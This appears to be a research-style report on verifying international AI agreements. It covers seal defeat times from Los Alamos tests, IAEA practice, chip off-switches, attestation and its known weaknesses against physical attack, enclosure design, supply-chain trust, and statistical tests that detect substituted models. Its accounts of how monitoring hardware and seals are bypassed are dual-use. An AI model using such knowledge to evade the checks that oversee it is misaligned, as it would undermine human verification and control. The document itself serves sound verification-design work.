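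The share used in nuclear safeguards comes to about 34 designs in 2005 and 46 in 2006. Johnston uses "nuclear safeguards" for both a country's protection of its own material and treaty inspections, so we cannot tell from these figures how many were IAEA seals. In the paper that accompanied the 2005 talk, which has the same title, *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) wrote more cautiously that at least 20 of the seals were in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

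The correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10, which surprised the researchers, who had expected expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.10, differences in price account for about 1 per cent of the variation in attack time (0.10 squared). In the 2006 data, an extra $100 in price went with an average of 27 more seconds of attack time. That estimate is uncertain, because the 2005 data gave a figure nearly six times as large. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, and in such a wide range a few very expensive seals can strongly affect the fitted line.

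A seal's level of technology correlated only weakly (0.19) with how long an attack took, and Johnston and colleagues found that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones. A verifier therefore can't assume that the most sophisticated seal is the right one for a data centre.

### What the attack times leave out

The published times cover only the minutes one person spends at the container. They leave out preparation, including the time needed to devise a successful attack, which had a median of 12 minutes and a mean of 2.3 hours in 2006. The attackers were also specialists who did this for a living. In Johnston's judgement, almost anyone with access to a hardware shop and a standard machine shop could carry out most of the attacks, but the published times are not those of beginners. However, the team used simple tools, and a government that wanted to defeat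 a particular seal could spend far more on it.

The tests covered only the seals, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed if a camera were watching the container, if specialists in Vienna compared the seal's markings with a record, or if inspectors could measure the contents again. Los Alamos itself said in 1997 that defeating a seal does not automatically mean the whole security programme has failed. A thief who gets past the seal on a uranium store still has to remove uranium, and the loss may show up in the accounts.

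That reassurance is weaker for the company's data centre, because counting or measuring the chips would not reveal which model they had run. Without some other record of the computing, verification depends more on the seal.

More encouragingly, most of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures. Many involved small changes to how people make, attach or inspect a particular seal. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never adopted such changes.

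The IAEA is concerned that somebody could bypass and repair its devices or counterfeit them, according to a Sandia announcement republished by DSIAC, a US defence information centre. The agency's new passive seal has patterns etched into its parts to prevent undetected copying. Its public descriptions of the seal give no attack times, so outsiders cannot compare it with the designs Los Alamos tested. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists areas in which the IAEA wants outside support. These include more secure containment systems and better ways to assess how new technology could make unattended equipment vulnerable, though neither is among the agency's 17 highest priorities.

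### When the other side owns the building

Johnston's team thought that nuclear inspectors had borrowed too much from ordinary security. In what they call domestic safeguards, a country protects its own material from thieves. The defenders own the building, choose the staff and can keep their methods secret, while the attackers are usually few and have limited means. In a treaty inspection, by contrast, the party that might cheat is a government, which owns the building and can use its staff, its equipment and a national budget to defeat the seals. The inspectors are away most of the time and have to negotiate the details of their methods with the government they are checking.

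The company's data centre would already have guards, locked cages, cameras and access badges. These protect the company from other people, and the company controls them, so they would be weak evidence about the company's own conduct. A rival government could use the camera footage only if it had reason to believe nobody had altered it.

Data centres are in some ways harder to protect with seals than a nuclear store. Technicians are always around, have good reasons to handle the equipment and know it better than any inspector. The money and expertise available for tampering depend on who is cheating. A company deceiving its own national regulator might have to act alone, while one whose government wanted to break a treaty could get help from intelligence agencies.

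Seals can still be useful, but they have to work even if the other side knows exactly how they are built. A random pattern of scratches can do this, because knowing that the scratches exist does not help anyone reproduce them. Sandia National Laboratories is more optimistic than Johnston about borrowing between fields, and holds that safeguards measures can be adapted if designers consider who owns the items and who owns the monitoring system. For example, the IAEA's newer cameras keep their sensitive parts and data inside an electronically sealed core, so an outside technician can replace other parts without casting doubt on the pictures. Public-key cryptography also lets the agency share the cameras with a state or another inspectorate. In a data centre, a similar arrangement would let the company's own technicians do routine repairs on the verifier's equipment.

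### Counting chips and guarding them

An inventory system records what an organisation owns and where it is, and catches honest mistakes such as a crate on the wrong shelf. A security system has to work when somebody is trying to deceive it. Johnston and colleagues warn that organisations often buy a tool for inventory and gradually come to rely on it for security. Their examples include bar codes, radio tags and contact memory buttons, which are small data stores that a reader touches. They found it easy to copy such tags, move them to another object or feed the reader false information. They made a similar complaint about civilian GPS, whose signals carry no proof of where they come from. GPS is therefore poor evidence that a lorry is where it appears to be, although it works well for finding one.

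Data centres keep detailed inventories. Each machine has a serial number, and management software can list which chips are connected, how busy they are and which have failed. These records would be useful to a verifier, and in an honest data centre they would probably be accurate. But the company controls the software and computers that produce them, so it could alter the records to hide 500 chips or to report that idle chips were busy.

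The same caution applies to the serial-number checks in Shavit's proposal. A number printed on the casing is an inventory tag. A security tag would need an identity that is part of the chip and that nobody could move to another chip. Until a verifier has established that the chips have such an identity, a complete list of serial numbers is stronger evidence that the company has kept careful records than that the right chips are in the building.

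### Storing a secret instead of an alarm

A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it, or to fit a fresh counterfeit. Johnston's team regarded this as a basic flaw and proposed the reverse, which they call "anti-evidence". The verifier stores a secret in the seal at the start, and the seal destroys it as soon as it detects an opening. The inspector then checks for the secret and treats its absence as a sign of tampering. An intruder has no evidence to erase and cannot make a convincing copy without knowing the secret.

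One of its prototypes, the Time Trap, cost less than eight dollars in parts. It has a clock, a sensor, a small display and a secret way of computing a different code for each minute. When the sensor detects an entry, the device displays the time and the code for that minute, then erases the information needed to compute later codes. Suppose a technician secretly opens a cabinet at 1.22 pm on 3 March and the inspector arrives on 10 June. The device can then show only the code for 3 March. Without the earlier entry, it would have displayed the time of the inspector's own entry and a code that matched the verifier's records. Neither the technician nor anyone who builds an identical device can work out the June code.

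The team applied the same principle to live monitoring. An ordinary burglar alarm sends a signal when something is wrong, so an intruder can try to block the signal. In the "Town Crier" method, a sensor sends a short coded message at regular intervals while all is well, and if the messages stop, something is wrong. The messages need only a few bits a minute. Sandia National Laboratories has built a seal that loses its secret without having to detect tampering first. The seal is an adhesive film whose electrical resistance determines a secret key. Disturbing the film changes the key, so the seal can no longer respond correctly to its reader.

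This lesson carries over to data centres better than any of the others, because cabinets have a steady supply of power and a few bits a minute is a negligible load on a network built for AI. The company would still control the network, but blocking the messages would set off the alarm. Engineers who design protective enclosures for AI chips use the same principle when they make a device erase its keys if it is opened. However, the evidence for these seals is weaker than the argument for them, because most of it comes from their inventors, who had demonstrated more than 20 designs by 2005. The method also depends on the seal destroying the secret before anyone can read it, and on the verifier keeping its own copy safe.

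It also makes false alarms more troublesome, because a dead battery or a faulty sensor can look just like tampering. White and colleagues encountered false alarms with the Puck, a passive seal filled with coloured beads that turn black if air gets in. Of 83 prototypes they assembled for testing, one darkened on its own and four darkened when the researchers inserted the wire, or 6 per cent in all. The others deteriorated with age because the rubbery plugs around the wire slowly let in air, and within three or four months an untouched Puck could look as though it had been tampered with. At 55 °C and above, prototypes darkened visibly within days, which is a concern for equipment near hot computers.

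Even a much better seal could cause problems at scale. If one seal in a hundred failed each year, a data centre with 5,000 sealed cabinets would have about 50 unexplained alarms a year. Inspectors would have to investigate each one as a possible breach, and a company that wanted to open a cabinet could hope that they would mistake the alarm for another fault.

### Who attaches the seal

"Defeating seals is mostly about fooling people", Johnston said in a 2006 talk. In his view, inspectors need to understand the weaknesses of the seal they use, know which attacks are likely, and have handled seals that have been attacked. An inspector who has seen only intact seals may not recognise a good repair. A data-centre verifier would therefore need to pay for training and practice specimens as well as the seals.

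At sensitive sites, treaty inspectors are sometimes not allowed to touch the seal and have to stand by while the facility's own staff attach and remove it. Johnston and colleagues found that few seals, if any, were designed for the possibility that the person installing them wants them to fail. The company in the example would have strong reasons to insist that its own staff handle the seals. Its machines are expensive, a mistake could interrupt its service, and a foreign inspector reaching into the cabinet might leave something behind or take something away.

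Procedures can make up for some of this. The team mentions two that arms control specialists have used or proposed. In "choose or keep", the inspectors pick at random which of several identical items to use and keep another to take apart later, so neither side can safely rig just one of them. In "keep the used parts", the inspectors take the old seal away for examination. The company could easily accept this for a piece of wire, but it might object if the seal had spent a year recording data beside its chips.

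Inspectors can also be careless or dishonest. An inspector can report a conventional seal intact without having looked at it. The Time Trap requires the inspector to report a code that can only be learned by reading the seal, provided that headquarters does not reveal it in advance. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors, though they conceded that such checks cost money, raise privacy-law problems and cannot remove the risk. Data-centre inspectors would need similar scrutiny from both sides, since they could overlook a breach or carry away commercial secrets.

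### Testing before use

IAEA inspectors can use only sealing systems that the agency has authorised. Before the agency authorises a system, an independent body looks for weaknesses in it, and a favourable result is one of many requirements for use. In the late 1990s, for instance, Sandia National Laboratories assessed the electronic seal that the agency is now retiring.

Johnston's team found that ordinary security surveys tended to confirm that existing arrangements were fine. They recommended an adversarial assessment, in which people who are good at finding loopholes act as attackers and try to defeat the seal. Managers must then accept the results without punishing whoever delivers them. An assessment can prove that a seal has a weakness but not that it has none, because the assessors may have lacked time or imagination.

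If assessors first see a seal when it is finished, a bad result can waste years of work. In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that assessors work with the designers from the start. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how this approach produced an improved adhesive label for the IAEA. Involving assessors early reduces the risk of a late failure but adds to the cost and delays the seal's introduction.

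A seal for AI hardware would need assessors from several fields, because an attack might come through the cabinet, the electronics or the software that reads the seal. If rival governments were involved, the verifier's side would want to know whether the company could defeat the seal, and the company's side would want to know whether it contained a hidden microphone or transmitter. Each side would probably want its own experts to take examples apart, so the design would have to stay secure after both had studied it.

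## Protecting the hardware by showing tampering or by resisting it

Tamper-evidence works only if inspectors arrive in time to find a broken seal and the penalty is large enough to deter cheating. Engineers can instead try to make the hardware tamper-resistant, so that a chip stops working when someone opens its case or uses it for something an agreement forbids. If this worked, it would keep chips compliant even in buildings that inspectors never visit.

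Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, connect the choice between showing tampering and resisting it to the kind of cheat a verifier expects. A covert cheat wants to break an agreement while appearing to keep it, so discovery defeats the purpose. An overt cheat is leaving the agreement and doesn't care whether inspectors find broken seals. They think evidence of tampering is enough for checking how a party has used its chips. Enforcing a promise about future use requires chips that disable themselves, because a government that leaves an agreement keeps its chips.

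Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the verifier has an advantage against covert cheating, because the cheater has to escape notice every time and the verifier has to succeed only once. If inspections have a 1 per cent chance of exposing any one altered chip, someone who alters 500 chips has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.99^500). This calculation assumes that the chance of detecting each chip is independent of the others. But a method that leaves no trace on one chip will probably leave none on the other 499, and the Los Alamos team found such a method for every seal it studied.

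Evidence of tampering is also less useful when a small or quick breach can do the damage. Evading a limit on training takes thousands of chips, but stealing a model's weights might take only one. Training can also be quick. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, which took 54 days to train on 16,000 chips, and DeepSeek's V3, which took 56 days on 2,048. If inspectors came every three months, the company in the example could open its machines the day after a visit, train a forbidden model and copy the weights elsewhere before the next visit, when inspectors would see the damage too late to reverse the breach.

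### The case for settling for evidence

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty should ask for tamper-evident hardware, following the IAEA's model, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, sorted the published proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated the maturity of each. Some mechanisms have separate ratings for simpler and more demanding versions.

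| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | On-site inspection, rough monitoring of power use, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, locating chips by signal delay, attestation for commercial customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches, attestation that withstands a hostile government |
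| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that cannot start until several governments sign |

The top half of the table covers most of what a company's own government needs, and the bottom half covers most of what a treaty between rivals needs. On-site inspection is an important exception, since a treaty needs it and inspectors could start now. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of the literature, without a panel of experts, and secret work inside companies or governments may be further along.

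The argument for tamper evidence rests on three classes of adversary. Commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware and similar features can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government, working from a country that tolerates them, could also physically attack selected devices. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it, but they would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore considers the more serious threat from a state to be a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would carry it.

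Ansari therefore sets different standards for different classes. For firms and private groups, cheating should cost more than complying. An attack by a government should leave evidence that someone can find later by inspecting the chips, cutting some of them open or spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The company in the example could fall into the first class or the third, depending on whether its government was helping it.

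This standard works better against interference after delivery than against the factory flaw that Ansari worries about most. A chip with a planted flaw shows no sign of tampering, because nobody has altered it since it left the factory. Inspectors could find the flaw only if they knew what a chip without it looked like.

### Chips that stop without permission

Other researchers want to remove the option of cheating. The *flexHEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. These are chips that would give every party confidence that no other party had the "technical option" of breaking the rules alone. A deterrent works only on someone who fears the penalty. A government that thought a forbidden model would give it a decisive lead might accept any penalty, and inspectors who found its broken seals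 could not stop it.

Petrie designed a circuit for such a chip in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Thousands of small security blocks across the chip each control circuitry that it needs to work. A block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence containing that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. A valid licence tops up an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuitry and the chip's results become useless. According to Ansari, each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

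Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack, which take up a lot of space in payment cards. Petrie's blocks check licences with an elliptic-curve signature, and the manufacturer fixes the public key permanently in the chip. If elliptic curves are as weak as some cryptographers inferred from the NSA's advisory of December 2026, anyone able to exploit the weakness could forge licences, and the chips' owners could not install a new scheme. Petrie and Aarne want later designs to use quantum-resistant signatures.

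A milder version would slow the chip down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel has already used a similar lock commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. However, those customers had little reason to attack the lock with the resources of a state.

The main practical objection is how long this would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such features to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for leading-edge work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The memo's backers expected to show convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or the off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

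Governments can require new features in chips only while a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced ones. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. The development and roll-out times Ansari cites total five and a half to eight years, so a programme begun in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Cameras and seals, by contrast, can be added to chips the company already owns.

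### Attestation and confidential computing

Either approach is stronger if the verifier can find out what software a chip is running. Some current chips can report this in a signed statement called an attestation. On NVIDIA's H100, attestation works roughly as follows.

1. **Root key.** The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Measured start-up.** When the chip powers on, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. It also "measures" the software, which means computing a hash of each piece as it loads.
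3. **Signed report.** The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it, with a signature that the verifier can trace back to the root key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

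Confidential computing builds on this by creating a closed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are supposed to stay hidden even from the machine's owner. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), confidential computing first came to NVIDIA's AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Before that, the protection covered only a computer's main processor.

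This could give an inspector a reason to trust the computer in the company's data centre that hashes the model file. Software inside the protected area would hash the weights as it loaded them, and the chip's signed report would cover that software.

At best, the verifier learns that a genuine chip from a known manufacturer started with approved software and loaded a file with the right hash. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* adds the chip's serial number to what a customer could check this way. But each report covers one chip, and the company decides which chips to report on, so it could produce valid reports for 1,000 chips and leave out another 200. Petrie and Aarne also stress that a trusted execution environment makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop the owner from running other software outside it.

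Coverage was also limited. By their account, NVIDIA's version was still an early release in April 2025 and worked only within a single server, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips in many servers. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using the technology to build signed records of how a developer had trained a model. An auditor would still have had to read detailed logs of the code and data, which a company might be as reluctant to share as the weights.

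The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer, the factory that made it, whoever holds the keys that sign its firmware, and the maker of the main processor that takes part in the check. A US regulator checking a US company might reasonably trust them all, but a Chinese inspector checking the same company would be relying on American firms, or their suppliers, for evidence against it.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken such protections on current processors. Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks among the threats these protections are meant to stop, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The founder of the security company runZero, quoted in the article, found that exclusion surprising and thought that anyone counting on private computing in an untrusted data centre should change their mind.

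The exclusion makes more sense for the products' usual customers. A bank that rents chips from a cloud provider worries mainly about other customers and remote intruders, and it relies on the provider to guard the building. Under an AI agreement, however, the building's owner is the party that might tamper with the machines, and it can spend months alone with them.

Governance researchers had mostly expected this. Petrie and Aarne wrote before the article appeared that software backed by trusted execution environments was fast to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated owner. They thought it might be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat it. They saw it as a stopgap for verification between states, where it would need support from tamper-evident hardware, separate sensors and intelligence agencies looking for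 cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed extending attestation to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras whose feeds outsiders could view. Cankaya expects that somebody will have to guard the hardware for the foreseeable future.

### Enclosures for AI hardware

Engineers can try to protect a chip from an owner who has physical access to it by putting it in a box that reacts to being opened. The flexHEG design has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor, a small computer next to the AI chip, monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. It can then sign a certificate that the work passed, without revealing the model or the data. The secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor, and stops the owner from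 bypassing the processor or feeding it false readings.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which handles data passing between a server and the wider network. Several companies make these cards, and Amazon already uses its own as a security boundary in its cloud. In the "interlock" version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The designers then don't need to trust the AI chip's internal workings. They roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring H100s would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power.

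Three kinds of enclosure can protect the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that somebody opened it, so it probably needs no battery. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, and erases its keys or permanently disables the chip if the readings change. It needs a battery so that cutting the power does not switch off the sensors. The third kind works like Sandia's adhesive seal, except that the secret key comes from the enclosure's walls. Reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

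*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a sensor that monitors a whole computer case. A transmitter inside the case sends out a radio signal, and a receiver records how the surroundings alter it. Inserting or moving an object changes the received signal, and a large enough change sets off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests had used only metal probes.

Enclosures like these already protect the small processors that banks and others use to store encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken. It was unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a government. AI chips are harder to enclose because they can each give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric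 heater. The enclosure has to let air or liquid carry the heat away without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

Enclosures for AI chips are much less mature. A flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which gives the guarantee processor one source of data, but the prototype does not include an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. The enclosure work is small enough that a lack of money alone does not explain why nobody has published a tested design.

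The company TamperSec says it is further along. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's website, under the name Happel, as its example of a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips. In a job advertisement, Jonathan H writes that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip and stops attackers from stealing weights or disabling governance features. A job advertisement is weak evidence for such a remarkable claim. According to the description of a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), tamper-evident enclosures, secure start-up and cryptography all have limits against an adversary with unlimited time to study and alter the hardware.

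The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to release its first design profile in late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems later.

### Sealing a chip, a server, a rack or a room

The enclosure could surround one chip, the tray that holds a server, a rack of trays or a whole room. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, exposes more chips if somebody breaks in, and is more likely to contain something that needs repair.

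A rough count shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the company has 100 NVIDIA NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 AI chips, four to a tray, so the site has 1,800 trays and 7,200 chips. The Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or at most 363. At that rate, the company's chips would have up to 1,100 hardware faults a year.

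The count assumes that a technician has to open something to fix each fault, that one seal closes each enclosure, and that one seal in a hundred gives a false alarm each year. Llama 3 ran on older hardware, and operators can clear some faults with a restart, so the repair figures are probably too high.

| What the seal closes | Seals | Chips behind each seal | Average time between repairs behind one seal | False alarms a year |
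|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 7,200 | 1 | 6.5 years | 72 |
| Server tray | 1,800 | 4 | 20 months | 18 |
| Rack | 100 | 72 | 33 days | 1 |
| Room | 1 | 7,200 | 8 hours | almost none |

Sealing the room produces almost no false alarms, but technicians would break the seal three times a day, which would make it nearly useless. Sealing each chip almost never interferes with repairs, because a technician can replace a cable or a fan without touching the chip's enclosure, and can remove a failed chip with its seal intact. However, inspectors would have to check 7,200 seals and would get more than one false alarm a week. Sealing racks or trays falls between these two extremes. With sealed racks, inspectors would have an unbroken record of an average chip for about a month.

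The calculation changes if a false alarm destroys the chips. If each enclosure has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the company should expect to lose an average of 72 chips a year whether it seals individual chips, racks or the whole room. With sealed chips it loses them one at a time, with sealed racks it loses a whole rack about once a year, and with a sealed room it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. A verifier could seal a room and investigate every alarm, but no company would agree to a mechanism that destroys all the chips in the room when an alarm goes off. Petrie and Aarne therefore include a low false-alarm rate among their design requirements.

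Another option is never to open the enclosure. The operator would install more chips than it needed and leave failed ones in place. In the example, a rack sealed for a year would need to tolerate up to 11 faults, which could mean about 15 per cent spare capacity. This suits racks like the NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, but works less well for Google's chips, which pass data through their neighbours, so one failure causes problems for the others.

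Near-term proposals mostly protect the room and have people watch it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a regime as technically sufficient if every AI chip is in a monitored facility, inspectors at first have continuing physical access, and tamper-proof cameras monitor the work. It adds power and network traffic measurements and has the verifier re-run some of the declared work. Cankaya's version records everyone who enters and every device they handle, while inspectors check a random sample of any seals. Breaking a seal three times a day is less of a problem if a camera or guard records who did it.

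Some of the construction methods already exist. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for rooms built to US government rules for classified work, with radio shielding, double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the most sensitive weights. Like the company's existing locks and cameras, these protections are meant to stop thieves, so a foreign verifier would want to add its own cameras and guards.

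### Who makes the device

Neither side of a treaty would want to rely on the other's factories for the seals, cameras and guarantee processors. A prover that built the guarantee processor could include a way to cheat, while a verifier that built it could design it to send out the prover's secrets.

Letting both sides inspect a device has worked badly for electronics. Cankaya recounts that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can hide an alteration that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways of checking chips from design through production and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. They recommended that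 neutral bodies carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful because a guarantee processor can be far simpler than an AI chip. Its makers could publish the design, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen finished chips and compare the scans with the design. If one chip in a hundred had been altered and a scan always revealed the change, scanning 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling enough chips is therefore easy, but the argument depends on whether a scan would recognise the alteration. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two produce. One dishonest manufacturer could not then falsify the answer alone, though it might still be able to sabotage the system.

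Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* goes further, arguing that a verifiable supply chain is "within reach" and citing research on open designs, reference blueprints and ways of examining finished chips. This is hard to reconcile with what Ilhan and colleagues found, unless "verifiable" means good enough for a commercial customer. The necessary research is under way, but it is still some way from producing a method that two hostile governments would accept.

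Cankaya would rather avoid the problem, and recommends that the field put much less effort into complex chips that both sides trust. Each side would use its own processor and check the other's results. They would share only simple parts, such as a piece of fused glass that splits a beam of light, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to monitoring network traffic. The verifier's device sends out hashes, and a glass splitter gives the prover an identical copy of everything that leaves the device, so the prover can check that nothing else is going out.

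This seems the more promising route for a verifier that wants results soon, because the verifier can compare two outputs instead of working out what is inside a chip. The approach still needs guards, since Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is watching the building and that all traffic has to pass through the monitored links. Each side also has to trust its own equipment, which a country without an advanced chip industry may not be able to build.

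### Misuse of enforcement features

A chip that needs permission to keep running gives power to whoever grants that permission. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement, whatever its technical merits, because it would let a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, threaten everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by contrast, can report a state to others but cannot switch off its reactors. Chip registries and licences could also help an oppressive government control its own citizens, or help large AI companies keep out smaller rivals.

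Sabotage is another worry. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing a guarantee processor might hide a command in it that shuts down a rival's chips in a crisis, or introduce small errors that slow the rival's research without an obvious cause. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

Their main safeguard is shared control. The processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. With five governments and a requirement for three signatures, no two of them could impose a rule on the rest. But if the chips also needed regular licences with three signatures, any three governments could stop every chip covered by the agreement by refusing to sign. Raising the requirement to four would make it harder to impose a bad rule, but then only two governments would need to refuse. An owner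 with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would let new rules take effect sooner but give the owner less time to respond if the signatures stopped coming.

Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. This would protect a hospital or a university from a political dispute. The minimum would have to be low enough to leave no room for forbidden work but high enough to protect its users. Nobody could repair a security flaw in the guaranteed part without the owners' cooperation.

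Devices that only record what a chip has done avoid most of these dangers. They do not need compulsory updates, because each signed certificate shows which rules the chip applied, and the verifier can decide whether to accept it. They might also appeal to companies. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* compares the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when honest sellers could not prove how far a car had travelled. Odometers made cars easier to sell but could not stop a car from running.

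## Checking that the declared model is the one running

A company could show an inspector the approved file, keep every seal intact and still answer its users with a different model. A verifier needs evidence tied to the answers to rule that out. Researchers have published three kinds of check. The first is a statistical test on a model's answers, which anyone who can send it questions can run. The second is re-running past requests, which requires the company's records and a trusted machine that holds the weights. The third is a cryptographic proof, which requires the company to change how its service computes answers, though the verifier may never need to see the weights.

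Most of these researchers want to protect customers from firms that sell access to a large model but might save money by secretly sending some requests to a smaller one, or by quantizing the model more heavily than they admit. A government breaking a treaty would have other motives and a much bigger budget, so detection rates measured on resellers trying to save money probably overstate how often such a government would be caught.

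### Testing the answers from outside

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice will therefore usually get two different answers. A tester can't tell from one unexpected answer whether the declared model is running, and has to compare many answers.

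Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. They collected one set of answers from a commercial service and another from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. To compare two answers to the same question, they lined them up and counted the positions at which the text agreed. If *k* is the average of this count over many pairs, the distance between the two sets is

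*D* = *k*(service, service) + *k*(trusted, trusted) − 2*k*(service, trusted).

If the same model wrote both sets, answers agree about as often across the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero. The tester compares the trusted model with itself many times to measure how far *D* varies from zero by chance, and reports a mismatch only for larger values.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of quantization and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers offer models) that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some were further from the published weights than an entirely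 different model would have been, but the test could not show whether the cause was quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

A later study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found worse results among "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. The researchers sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints at three of these services and compared the answers with a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a model other than the one on sale. In a controlled trial with six endpoints whose models they knew, this fingerprinting method gave 3 per cent false alarms and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, compared with 4.67 and 18.67 per cent for the two-sample test. At a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by mistake, so false alarms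 alone do not explain the result unless the method works much worse outside the trial.

Two results from the same study are reasons to interpret matches and mismatches cautiously. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, a substitution unlikely to save the seller money. The three endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash all matched that model, but their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own service, and the fingerprint did not reveal what had gone wrong.

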